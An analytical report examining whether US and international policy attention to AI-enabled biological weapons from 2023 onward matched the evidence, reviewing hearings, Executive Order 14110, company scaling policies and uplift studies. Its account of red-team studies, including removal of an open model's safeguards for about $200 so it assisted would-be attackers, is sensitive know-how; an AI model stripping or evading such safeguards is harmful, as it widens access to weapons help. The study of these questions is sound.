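# Did policy attention to AI-enabled biological weapons track the evidence?

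## What would it mean for policy attention to track the evidence?

Biological weapons use living organisms, or the toxins they make, to cause disease and death. Attacks with them have been rare. Since 2023 many politicians, researchers and AI companies have argued that artificial intelligence could make such attacks easier, and this has become a leading argument for regulating the most advanced AI systems. It mostly concerns large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT or Claude, which are trained on text and can answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. A related worry concerns biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data that predict or design proteins, genomes and other biological structures.

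Policy attention came before the first controlled studies, which makes it hard to tell whether the attention was warranted. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) that within two to three years AI could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large biological attack. Reuters headlined its story on the hearing *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*. The first controlled studies came out six months later. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND Corporation report, found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with and without LLMs. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a mild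 benefit at most, too small to be conclusive.

The companies nonetheless grew more alarmed. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* set out stronger safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4. A month later, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* warned that the company expected its coming models to be able to give novices meaningful help in creating biological threats. In February 2026, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported a laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. LLMs made no significant difference to how many novices completed the core tasks.

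The null results count less against the people who raised the alarm than they first appear to. A null result means only that researchers found no statistically significant difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. The studies also tested models that were already available, while the warnings were largely about models that had not yet been built.

### How an LLM could matter, and what may still stand in the way

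*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a review of the published research, describes a biological attack as a chain of steps running from a malicious intention through an idea and biological data to a living agent, which the attacker must then test and release. An LLM could in principle gather information scattered across many sources, suggest why a procedure failed, and help plan the organisational side of an attack, which evaluators have studied less than the laboratory side.

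Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, disputes sceptics' earlier argument that a search engine already gives access to the same information. He says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a February 2026 news feature, that getting a synthesised answer to a typed question is very different from hunting for the pieces and probably failing. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a similar finding from the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review, that AI systems can lower barriers of expertise by combining information already online and tailoring advice. The legal blog Inside Privacy notes the report's caveat that nobody knows how much this raises real-world risk while practical barriers remain.

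Those barriers are mostly physical. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a design on a computer harms no one until somebody produces it. Production takes materials and equipment. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, cites virologists who regard suitable laboratories as expensive to assemble and hard to acquire unnoticed. One safeguard at this stage is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check the order and the customer's identity.

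Production also takes tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that people gain by doing and find hard to write down. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, distinguish three kinds. Weak tacit knowledge is what people could write down but have not. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill of hand and eye, learned through practice or from a teacher. Collective tacit knowledge arises when specialists from different fields work together. Jefferson and colleagues were writing about an earlier scare, over synthetic biology, and used an analogy from aeronautics, where standard, well-understood parts do not enable just anyone to build and fly an aeroplane.

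The distinction matters more now than it did in 2014, because an LLM should be much better at supplying weak tacit knowledge than the somatic kind. Götting suspects that some know-how counts as tacit only because no human can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience. If so, text-trained systems may get further than the older literature suggests. Ho and Berg also think that sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of hands-on skill, and note that many people already have access to laboratories. Brent and McKelvey (2025) make the strongest claim, arguing in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that existing models can guide motivated users to develop biological weapons.

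How much an LLM's help matters depends on who receives it, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose success takes four steps, and an untrained person has one chance in ten at each. The overall chance is one in 10,000. An LLM that raises one step to five in ten multiplies the overall chance by five, but leaves it at only one in 2,000. A trained person might have nine chances in ten at three of the steps and one in ten at the last. Raising that last step to five in ten increases the overall chance from about 7% to about 36%. Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices.

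Lack of motive is also a barrier, perhaps the largest. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, and hardly any of their holders have tried to hurt anyone with what they know. Steph Batalis of CSET told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in history. That is too few to say with confidence whether lack of knowledge is the barrier that has held attackers back.

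### Ranking the evidence by its closeness to real risk

The dispute is about uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers make uplift a core measure of AI safety, and notes that current evaluations rely on other measures. Direct evidence of uplift comes from comparing people who have AI with a control group that does not. All other evidence is indirect, including test scores, expert judgement and extrapolation from trends.

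SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* sorts the evidence into four tiers: theoretical arguments, tests of models, real-world uplift studies and actual incidents. Six finer categories are more useful here because much of the disagreement is about differences within those tiers. They are listed below by how close the evidence is to real harm, not by its quality, since a careful benchmark can be better evidence than a sloppy trial.

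A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which AI systems, and sometimes human experts, are scored. Benchmarks are repeatable and allow comparison between models. They are most useful for ruling out danger, since a model that does badly even when testers have tried hard to get good answers from it probably cannot teach anyone much. A high score is much harder to interpret, because the answers may have leaked into the training data or the questions may have little to do with what goes wrong in a laboratory. Scores can also understate what a model can do, because a persistent user with better tools may get more out of it than the testers did. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, benchmarks can largely no longer rule out danger, since models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks.

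In **red-teaming**, people play the part of an adversary to see what a system could contribute to harm. This can show that a model will produce a worrying answer, but without a control group it cannot show that the answer was more useful than what a search would have found. Peppin and colleagues make this objection to an early exercise in which students used chatbots to explore how to cause a pandemic. Mouton and colleagues also called their work a red-team study, but it belongs in the next category because they assigned some teams to use only the internet.

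In controlled written tasks, researchers give one group an LLM and another group only the internet, and compare what they write. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) extends the format to eight sets of biology questions and computer-based tasks, some of which require programming. These studies are direct evidence of uplift, but only on written and computer-based tasks. OpenAI conceded about its own experiment that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat. A written test also doesn't show whether the person who took it could carry out the work.

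In **laboratory trials**, participants do harmless stand-in tasks with real equipment, which tests their practical skill as well as their reading. The trials only loosely match a real attack, and they can overstate or understate what an attacker could do. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find. But a real attacker might have more time and determination than a paid volunteer, or be better at getting answers out of an LLM.

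Trials can also lack the statistical power to detect a real effect. So few people in either group finished the core tasks that Hong and colleagues put their chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success at about 36%. Trials are slow, too. METR counted four frontier models launched while this one was running. Cost is less of an obstacle. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, against an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks, although developers can rerun a benchmark cheaply on every new model.

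**Quantitative risk estimates** combine the number of people who might attempt an attack with their chances at each step, with and without AI. They rank high because only this kind of evidence expresses what a government needs to know, which is how much more likely a catastrophe has become. But they add no new observations. Their inputs come from the other categories or from expert guesses, and can have little support. For example, Peppin and colleagues cite a figure of only some 30,000 people in the world with the necessary skills and access to materials. An error in such a number directly changes the final estimate.

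**Recorded misuse.** A real attack or near miss would be the most direct evidence. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, knew of no reported case of biological misuse involving AI, and Transformer wrote in February 2026 that no AI-enabled bioattack had happened. This is only mildly reassuring, because such attacks are so rare that a large proportional increase in risk could go unnoticed for years. A recorded case might not be conclusive either. SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who were almost capable without AI, so investigators would have to work out whether AI's help had made the difference.

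### Four grades of policy attention

Attention needs a scale as well, since a line in a summit statement is a much smaller response than a legal duty.

The lowest grade of policy attention is a mention, in which a document lists biological risk among other risks and no specific action follows. The European Union's AI Act, which notes biological risks in its treatment of "systemic risks" from general-purpose models, is close to this grade.

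The next form of policy attention is ranking biological weapons first among the listed risks. Amodei recommended to the Senate that misuse of biology and other threats to national security have "top priority in testing". Ranking affects testing even without new law, because testers have limited time and examine the top-ranked risks first.

The third grade of policy attention is an institution or a budget. The British and American governments set up AI safety institutes, whose work included developing biological tests. Budgets are a good check on rhetoric. In March 2024, when biological risk was prominent in speeches, Walsh reported that lawmakers were expected to cut the budget of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the American institute.

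A binding duty ranks highest. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most advanced systems to test whether they could help produce biological or nuclear weapons, and to report the results to the government. It also set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Company rules are harder to rank. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards, but the company set these rules itself and can change them.

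Higher grades of attention ought to need more evidence because they impose a greater burden. A mention imposes almost none, but a duty takes companies time and money to meet, and strict safeguards can lead models to refuse legitimate questions from scientists.

### Three verdicts

Attention ran *ahead of the evidence* if, at the time, neither measurements nor reasonable forecasts supported a response of that grade. A binding duty that rested only on uncontrolled red-teaming and a vague sense of progress would count. So would a speech that presented a possible future as the present, a habit that Jefferson and colleagues criticised in the debate over synthetic biology. Peppin and colleagues came close to this view in December 2024, when they concluded that the available science did not support the popular concerns. The case would be stronger if policymakers had also neglected better-supported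 measures, and CSET warns that a focus on AI can distract from older gaps in biosecurity. Null results alone would not prove that attention ran ahead of the evidence, because a critic would also have to show that the forecasts were poor.

Attention was *justified by forecasts* if people had good reason to expect a dangerous capability and good reason to act before it arrived. The forecast should have a date and a stated basis, and the response should be proportionate to it. Early action is easier to justify when safeguards take a long time to build. METR notes that recent safeguards against weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months. Early action is also easier to justify because missing a real danger could be catastrophic, while a false alarm usually is not. Ho and Berg reasoned this way about Claude Opus 4. They found no strong evidence that LLMs could enable amateurs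 to make biological weapons, but still judged Anthropic "largely justified" in its precautions. There should also be some finding that would lead to scaling back the response. Anthropic met that condition in writing, stating that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further tests put the model below the threshold.

Attention was *later vindicated* if the danger turned out to be real. The best evidence short of an attack would be a laboratory trial showing that AI gives substantial uplift to people who could plausibly misuse it. Rising benchmark scores would confirm a forecast about models' knowledge, but they would not show that anyone had become more dangerous. Effective safeguards make vindication harder to judge because they prevent the incidents that would have shown they were needed.

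Whether people were justified depends on what they knew when they acted, not on what happened afterwards. Hong and colleagues surveyed specialists and experienced forecasters, who expected 27% of novices with LLMs to complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without. The actual results were 5.2% and 6.6% respectively. The forecast was wrong, but that does not make it unreasonable, given how well the models had done on benchmarks. Likewise, a careless prediction that comes true by luck deserves little credit.

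A claim about current models also needs different evidence from a claim about future ones. Amodei made both when he told senators that the systems of 2023 could fill in some of the difficult steps towards a weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably", and that there was a substantial risk that their successors would fill in all the rest within two to three years. The RAND study tested models from the summer of 2023, so it bears on his claim about the present but hardly at all on his forecast. Mouton and colleagues noted that they had not measured how far those models were from the knowledge an attacker would need.

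The forecast's window ran from July 2025 to July 2026. The laboratory trial took place just as the window opened, and stronger models appeared before it closed, so the trial is relevant to the forecast but does not settle it. Amodei also made the forecast conditional on developers and governments failing to put appropriate safeguards in place. Companies have since added safeguards, so a fair test of his forecast has to measure what the models can do without them.

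## How did biological misuse become central to AI policy in 2023?

Amodei's July 2023 forecast became the best-known biological warning that year, but it was not the first. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Congresswoman Anna Eshoo urged the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to address biosecurity risks from AI. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, cited her appeal a year later in *Testimony of Tom Inglesby, MD* (2023). By then the subject had moved from letters and testimony into an executive order, an international declaration and a leading AI company's written rules.

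The record of this rise is a list of events at which somebody mentioned biology, not a count of how often it came up in hearings, bills or newspaper articles about AI. Such a list makes the topic look more dominant than it was. The same politicians were also paying attention to elections, privacy, jobs and faked images, and they discussed these more than biology at the most famous of the events.

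### February to April: early warnings

Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, spoke to three congressional committees in seven weeks, and did not connect AI to biological threats until the second appearance. On 28 February, he described synthetic biology and AI to the House intelligence committee as separate dangers. In that statement, *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (2023), he attributed the threat of new viruses to synthetic biology and the threats of cyberattacks and disinformation to AI.

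Eight days later he connected the two in a statement to the Senate homeland security committee, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023). It named three dangers from AI: new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation and the design of advanced biological weapons, in that order. He cited no study of the biological risk, and more investment in biosecurity was the last of his eight recommendations. On 19 April he told a Senate armed services subcommittee that he was kept up at night by the use of AI to develop cyber weapons and bioweapons for which there were no reliable defences. RAND summarised this testimony as *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

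All three appearances count as mentions, the lowest grade of attention, because a witness can recommend actions but can't commit anyone to taking them. Attendance in March was also low. The trade news site MeriTalk reported that few Republican members came because of a dispute with Democrats over witness testimony.

In March, Matheny feared that AI would help design pathogens more destructive than natural ones, which would mostly help people who already had a laboratory and knew how to use it. In the summer, the dominant fear became that a chatbot would guide people who otherwise lacked the expertise to make a weapon.

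Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought that second fear to the White House. His company, Gryphon Scientific, had been testing LLMs for their developers since February 2023, at first for Anthropic. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), he came to brief officials with a small black box of test tubes. They held ingredients that a chatbot had told him to use and that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly. Bloomberg's podcast episode *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* dates the visit to April 2023 and says it alarmed White House officials.

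The box dramatized the risk more than it measured it. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an opinion article for TIME, Hersman and Nelson (2026) say it showed officials how rapidly AI had "collapsed the barriers" to engineering bioweapons. Casagrande himself claimed less. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (December 2023), he said that red-teaming alone could not show whether a model's information was enough to enable an attack.

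The four-grade scale excludes private briefings because they don't commit the government to anything. This briefing may still have mattered more than Matheny's public testimony. The executive order followed six months later, but the dates alone cannot show that the briefing influenced it.

### July: voluntary commitments and a Senate hearing

On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts. The White House gave biosecurity and cybersecurity as examples of the most significant risks that the tests should guard against. Placing biosecurity among the most significant risks counts as a ranking, the second grade of attention. The promises had no legal force, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing four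 days later, called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

Some responses to the announcement highlighted issues other than biology. Reuters illustrated the commitments with watermarking, which means marking AI-generated content so people can recognise it. Mark Warner, chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to President Biden on 24 July asking for more. The Washington Times (2023) reported that his requests concerned non-consensual images, facial recognition, social scoring and "cyber chaos", among other things.

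The hearing on 25 July was the Senate Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year, according to *The Future is Here* (2023), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The witnesses were Amodei and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In his written statement, Amodei said he feared large-scale misuse of AI in cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry "and especially biology". He drew on an unpublished six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts.

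His claim combined a finding about current models with a forecast about their successors (first row of the table below). He predicted that the risk would arise "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

That condition was the first part to be dropped. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that Amodei left it out when he read his opening remarks aloud. By then Blumenthal, who had read the written statements beforehand, had already given his own version. The press reports that followed also left out the condition.

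| Version | What AI could do in 2023 | When the serious risk would come | Conditional on missing safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, written statement | Fill in some steps, "incompletely and unreliably" | Two to three years | Yes |
| Amodei, opening remarks | The same | Two to three years | No |
| Blumenthal, opening remarks | Not stated | Two years, perhaps less | No |
| Reuters | Fill in some steps, but not yet help to build a weapon | "Medium-term" | No |
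| The Washington Times | Fill in some steps, "incompletely and unreliably" | Two to three years | No |

Amodei had warned about what could happen if nobody acted. Without that condition, his warning reads as a forecast of what will happen anyway.

Otherwise the press did reasonably well. Reuters cut Amodei's sentence off before "incompletely and unreliably", but told readers that AI was not yet capable of helping to build a biological weapon, which conveys much the same thing. The Washington Times opened by stating flatly that new AI tools "will fuel" the spread of bioweapons, then gave the qualified version further down. In *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns*, Kasperowicz (2023) wrote for Fox News that AI "could be just a few years away" from giving bad actors this capacity, which is close to what Amodei said. Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary Committee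 Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023), also a law firm's note, understated the urgency by placing biological weapons among the "longer-term risks", although Amodei had called them medium-term and kept the long-term category for AI that escapes human control.

Amodei's own wording also became looser during the afternoon. His prepared text described a "substantial risk", but he later spoke of biological risks that were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". Near the end, Senator Josh Hawley asked what Congress should do, and Amodei said that he would "target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024". In that answer he again made the risk conditional, warning of "a really bad time" if nothing was in place to restrain what people could do with AI systems.

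Blumenthal changed Amodei's claim more than any journalist did. He shortened the timeline and attributed it to "a number of you", although Amodei was the only witness to put a date on biological danger in spoken testimony. Blumenthal later asked about a superhuman AI that could develop a pandemic virus "on its own", whereas Amodei had been talking about people misusing a tool. In his answer, Amodei separated the two again, placing the biological risks in two to three years and truly autonomous systems some time after that.

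Senators of both parties voiced alarm about AI at the hearing, but the focus on biology came mostly from Amodei. In the transcript, only Blumenthal of the four senators who spoke raised biology, and even he began his questions with the 2024 election. Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, chip factories in Taiwan and the pay of Kenyan contractors. Amy Klobuchar asked about deepfakes and scams, and Marsha Blackburn about privacy and musicians' livelihoods. The Reuters headline nevertheless described senators of both parties as "focusing on biological attack". Reuters quoted Hawley on making the technology good for the American people, but that remark came from a passage on workers, families and the power of large companies.

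The hearing also did not create any legal duty. Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, said he wanted to use it to write enforceable laws, and Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests that put national security risks first. On the scale of attention, this counts as a ranking by a prominent witness, which Blumenthal took up but his colleagues largely did not.

### October and November: the executive order and the Bletchley Declaration

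Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Most of it concerned subjects other than biology, including competition, workers, discrimination, privacy and the government's own use of AI, but biology came at or near the front of the parts on security. The order gave special attention to dual-use foundation models, which it described as powerful general-purpose systems that could pose serious risks to security. Its first example of such a risk was making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, followed by powerful cyberattacks and evasion of human control.

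The strongest provision required companies developing these models to tell the Department of Commerce about their training, how they protected the finished model and the results of red-teaming. Until the government had issued guidance on testing, the reports had to include whatever the companies had found about biological weapons. This duty was binding, the highest grade, but fairly light. The order set no standard that a model had to meet and did not stop a company from releasing one that had done alarmingly well in testing. The general computing threshold was also higher than any model then on the market is thought to have needed, so the duty applied to future systems. That fits Amodei's forecast better than any claim about the chatbots of 2023.

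Other provisions belong to the third grade, institutions and budgets. The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on evaluating how AI could cause harm, with "cybersecurity and biosecurity" as its examples, according to News From The States, a network of state news outlets. It also told the Department of Energy to build tools and testing facilities, which Inglesby describes as covering biological capabilities. On the same day that it imposed the reporting duty, the government ordered research into the danger. The order asked the Department of Homeland Security to assess whether AI could help people make CBRN weapons, and the Department of Defense to pay for a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity.

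The order also dealt with DNA synthesis. The White House science office was to set out how companies should screen orders for genetic material, and agencies that fund life-science research would require their grant recipients to buy only from companies that followed those rules. This was arguably the order's best-founded biological measure, because it would also hinder an attacker who had never used AI. But it applied only to buyers with federal funding, and Inglesby asked Congress to extend the requirement to everybody.

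Vice President Kamala Harris spoke in London two days later, on the first day of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. She warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions", as reported in Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023). CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), a report from a Washington think tank, describes Harris as concerned that such weapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity", but she used those words about cyberattacks and bioweapons together. She went on to argue that harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and faked images, also demanded action. People who quote the speech as a sign of biological alarm usually leave out that argument.

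The Bletchley Declaration, which came out of the summit, had broader support but weaker content. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed it along with the European Union. It listed cybersecurity and biotechnology, in that order, as fields in which the signatories were especially concerned about misuse or loss of control, and added disinformation. It referred to biotechnology in general rather than biological weapons, and it required no country to act on either. It therefore did more than mention biotechnology but did not rank it against other risks. The AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced around the same time were a stronger form of attention, because they could test models for biological risks.

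On 8 November, a Senate health subcommittee held a hearing on AI in health care. Inglesby used much of his testimony to argue that biosecurity deserved the "highest priority" in the government's work on AI and biology, and he discussed the threats from both LLMs and biological design tools. He asked Congress to expand DNA screening, require developers of high-risk models to test them, have an agency audit the results, and commission a rapid assessment of whether the executive order went far enough.

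Some of the apparent agreement by this stage came from people citing one another, so their statements were not all separate findings of a danger. Amodei's July statement cited Matheny's March testimony. To show that leaders in technology and government ranked these risks among their most serious, Inglesby cited the Reuters story about Amodei's hearing, Eshoo's appeal, a White House fact sheet and an event held by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit. That does not make any of them wrong, and Inglesby said he had also been briefed on early technical studies, which he found "quite worrying".

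Doubts had also appeared in the press. A week after the health hearing, a Semafor reporter wrote that there was not yet enough evidence that LLMs would increase the risk of bioterrorism. She quoted Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former Soviet and American bioweapons scientists, on how much the work depends on laboratory experience. She also noted that people were repeatedly citing bioweapons as a reason for caution about open-source AI, meaning models that anybody can download and modify. By November, then, the biological argument was already part of a wider dispute over who should have access to the technology.

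### September and December: the first company frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September, between the Senate hearing and the executive order. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic put its existing models at the second level. Models at this level might show early signs of danger, such as giving instructions for a biological weapon that were too unreliable to use or no better than what a search engine could find. A model would reach the third level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or if it showed some limited ability to act autonomously. Anthropic promised stronger security and stricter release conditions for third-level models.

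OpenAI followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which used four levels, from low to critical, to rate each of four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and the model's ability to act autonomously. A model would count as high-risk in the CBRN category if, for instance, it gave somebody with only basic training in a relevant field enough help to create a threat. OpenAI said it would not release a model that still scored high after safeguards.

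Both documents listed biology as one of several dangers, though Anthropic's used it as the main example. Their rules set out what would happen if a model proved dangerous, which the executive order did not, but no outside authority could enforce them.

The companies had also committed themselves to measuring uplift, which was still largely unmeasured. Anthropic's third level depended on how a model compared with search engines and textbooks. On 6 December Casagrande sent his written statement to "Risk, Alignment and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", a forum on AI convened by Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. He was dismayed by what the models could already do, but he also told the senators that nobody had yet run a large enough experiment to establish how much LLMs would help somebody trying to misuse biology.

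## What evidence was available in 2023?

In December 2023, Casagrande told senators that nobody had yet run a large enough experiment. Only four studies of LLMs and biological weapons were available to policymakers that year. Anthropic had tested its own model with biosecurity experts; researchers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had twice watched volunteers question chatbots; and RAND had released early findings from an unfinished study. Real cases provided no evidence either, since Walsh still knew of no reported misuse in March 2024.

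None of the four reported how people with an LLM did compared with people who had only the internet, so they are indirect evidence of uplift. One is good evidence on a different question.

### The four studies

Anthropic's study was probably the most influential, because Amodei based his Senate testimony on it, and it is also the one outsiders know least about. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), Anthropic's short public account, came out the day after the hearing. Over six months, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of the company's model, using a version without the monitoring applied to ordinary users. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level. Such answers were infrequent in most of the areas they studied but not in others, which Anthropic did not name. Larger models also seemed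 more capable than smaller ones.

Anthropic concluded that an LLM without safeguards could let someone trying to misuse biology work faster than with the internet alone. It thought the effect was "likely small today" but growing fairly fast, and that it could become serious within two to three years. The comparison with the internet was a judgement, because Anthropic still listed measuring the speed-up against a search engine among the experiments it wanted to run.

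Expert judgement has some value as evidence here, because specialists know roughly what is in the textbooks. Amodei told the Senate that the model could partly fill in some steps that people could not look up on Google. But specialists also know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so nobody could tell from their sessions how far a novice would get with the same model.

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) described an exercise at MIT in which non-scientists asked chatbots how somebody might cause a pandemic. ("Dual-use" means useful for both good and harm.) Three groups of three or four students and instructors had an hour with GPT-4 and several other chatbots, and could use search engines on their own devices. By the end, the chatbots had named four viruses as candidates and explained in outline how scientists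 obtain such viruses. The researchers kept no detailed records and relied on what each group reported afterwards.

"Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?" described its work in the methods section as a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment. It also acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. Its abstract went much further, predicting that LLMs would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists had credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. An hour of conversation with chatbots cannot support that prediction, since nobody in the exercise tried any laboratory work.

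In the autumn, two of those researchers, Emily Soice and Kevin Esvelt, ran a larger exercise with other colleagues, described in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). It tested open models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The researchers recruited 17 people, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. For one to three hours, the participants played would-be attackers who openly said they wanted to obtain a virus from a past pandemic. They questioned two versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta: one that still had its safeguards and one from which outside developers had removed them.

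The safeguarded version almost always refused to help, while the altered version almost always tried to. No participant gathered all the necessary information, although one came very close. The researchers reported that they could get a complete answer from the altered version in under an hour, but they already knew the subject and could ignore the model's mistakes.

This study compared a model with safeguards to the same model without them. It is good evidence that safeguards on an open model are easy to remove. The researchers estimated that removing them cost about $200, while training the model from scratch would have cost millions. Measuring uplift would have required a third condition, in which people had no LLM. The researchers drew up their scoring checklist from published sources, so the information was available elsewhere, but the study did not show whether the same people could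 have found it with a search engine in the same few hours.

RAND planned to make that comparison, but Mouton and colleagues had no results from it when they published their preliminary report in October 2023. They reported that LLMs could produce concerning text and left the practical effect to future research. RAND likewise told its newsletter subscribers that it remained to be seen whether existing LLMs posed a new level of threat beyond the harmful information already online. In January 2024, Mouton and colleagues reported that they had found no significant difference.

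| Study | Who used the LLM | Time | Main result | Internet-only group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, June | Three groups of three or four non-scientists | One hour | Outline information about four candidate viruses | No |
| Anthropic, July | Biosecurity experts, number not given | More than 150 hours | Some expert-level answers; effect "likely small today" | No |
| Gopal and colleagues, October | 17 people, from non-experts to graduate students | One to three hours each | Nobody obtained complete information; one came close | No |
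| RAND preliminary report, October | Red teams | Up to 80 hours per person | Concerning text; practical effect unknown | Planned, but no results yet |

### Why uplift needs a control group

A study that tests only people with a chatbot cannot show whether they did better than they would have with a search engine. Suppose that volunteers with a chatbot find six of the ten facts on a checklist. If similar volunteers with only a search engine find two, the chatbot has added four. If they find six, it has added nothing, and if they find seven, the chatbot has led to one fewer fact being found.

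The last possibility was a real one in 2023. Gopal and colleagues noted that their participants wasted considerable time on false statements and invented references. Some of them might have done better with a search engine.

Participants' opinions do not supply the missing evidence. All but one of the 17 found the altered model much more helpful than the safeguarded one, but the safeguarded model refused nearly every request. Both exercises also allowed web searches, which makes it harder to tell how much participants learned from the chatbot. A comparison group with only internet access could address this. OpenAI's own study randomly assigned 100 people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4.

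Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that everything was already online, and replied that they had never claimed LLMs provide information unavailable elsewhere. They argued, as Götting later did, that an LLM's convenience matters in itself. They added that more people may try a project if it looks easier.

This argument is reasonable, and it refutes the crude view that public information cannot become more dangerous. But researchers can measure ease by recording how long people take and how many finish, with and without an LLM. The argument is a good reason to make that comparison, which the study did not do.

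### Where the citations led

By the autumn, people were citing this research in the dispute over open models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that some models likely to appear soon might be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. Biological weapons were one of its main examples.

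In the essay *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a pseudonymous writer called 1a3orn followed up every citation about biological risk in a policy paper on open-source AI. 1a3orn posted the essay in early November on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk.

The essay proposes two tests for any argument that open LLMs are a biological danger. Such an argument needs evidence that an LLM provides something people cannot easily get elsewhere (the "principle of substitution") and that a lack of information is what stops people from making weapons (the "blocker principle"). The essay gives the example of nuclear weapons, where the main obstacle is probably getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little.

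According to 1a3orn, none of the citations passed. Some were background papers about what LLMs can do in chemistry, or policy statements that mostly cited other policy statements. Others were company documents, and the policy paper sometimes claimed more than these supported. For example, it cited OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 for the claim that the model could re-engineer known harmful compounds. The closest passage 1a3orn could find was about compounds whose details were publicly available online, which is little evidence that GPT-4 offered an advantage over the internet.

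Only two citations looked like scientific work on whether LLMs raise the risk of biological weapons. One was the MIT classroom exercise, and the other was an essay by the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which contained no experiment. Sandbrink argued that LLMs can combine sources, adapt an explanation to a beginner and point out things the user didn't know to ask about. He also called it an open question whether current LLMs taught dangerous topics any better than search engines. One of his four arguments about LLMs relied mainly on the classroom exercise, so the two citations were not fully independent.

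1a3orn rated Anthropic's statements as the best of this evidence, and "more than zero". But the policy paper cited both the company's account and a newspaper article about Amodei's testimony, which a reader could easily mistake for two findings, although both came from one study. Nobody outside the company could tell how large the "small" effect was, or whether the experts had spent comparable time trying to find the same answers by searching.

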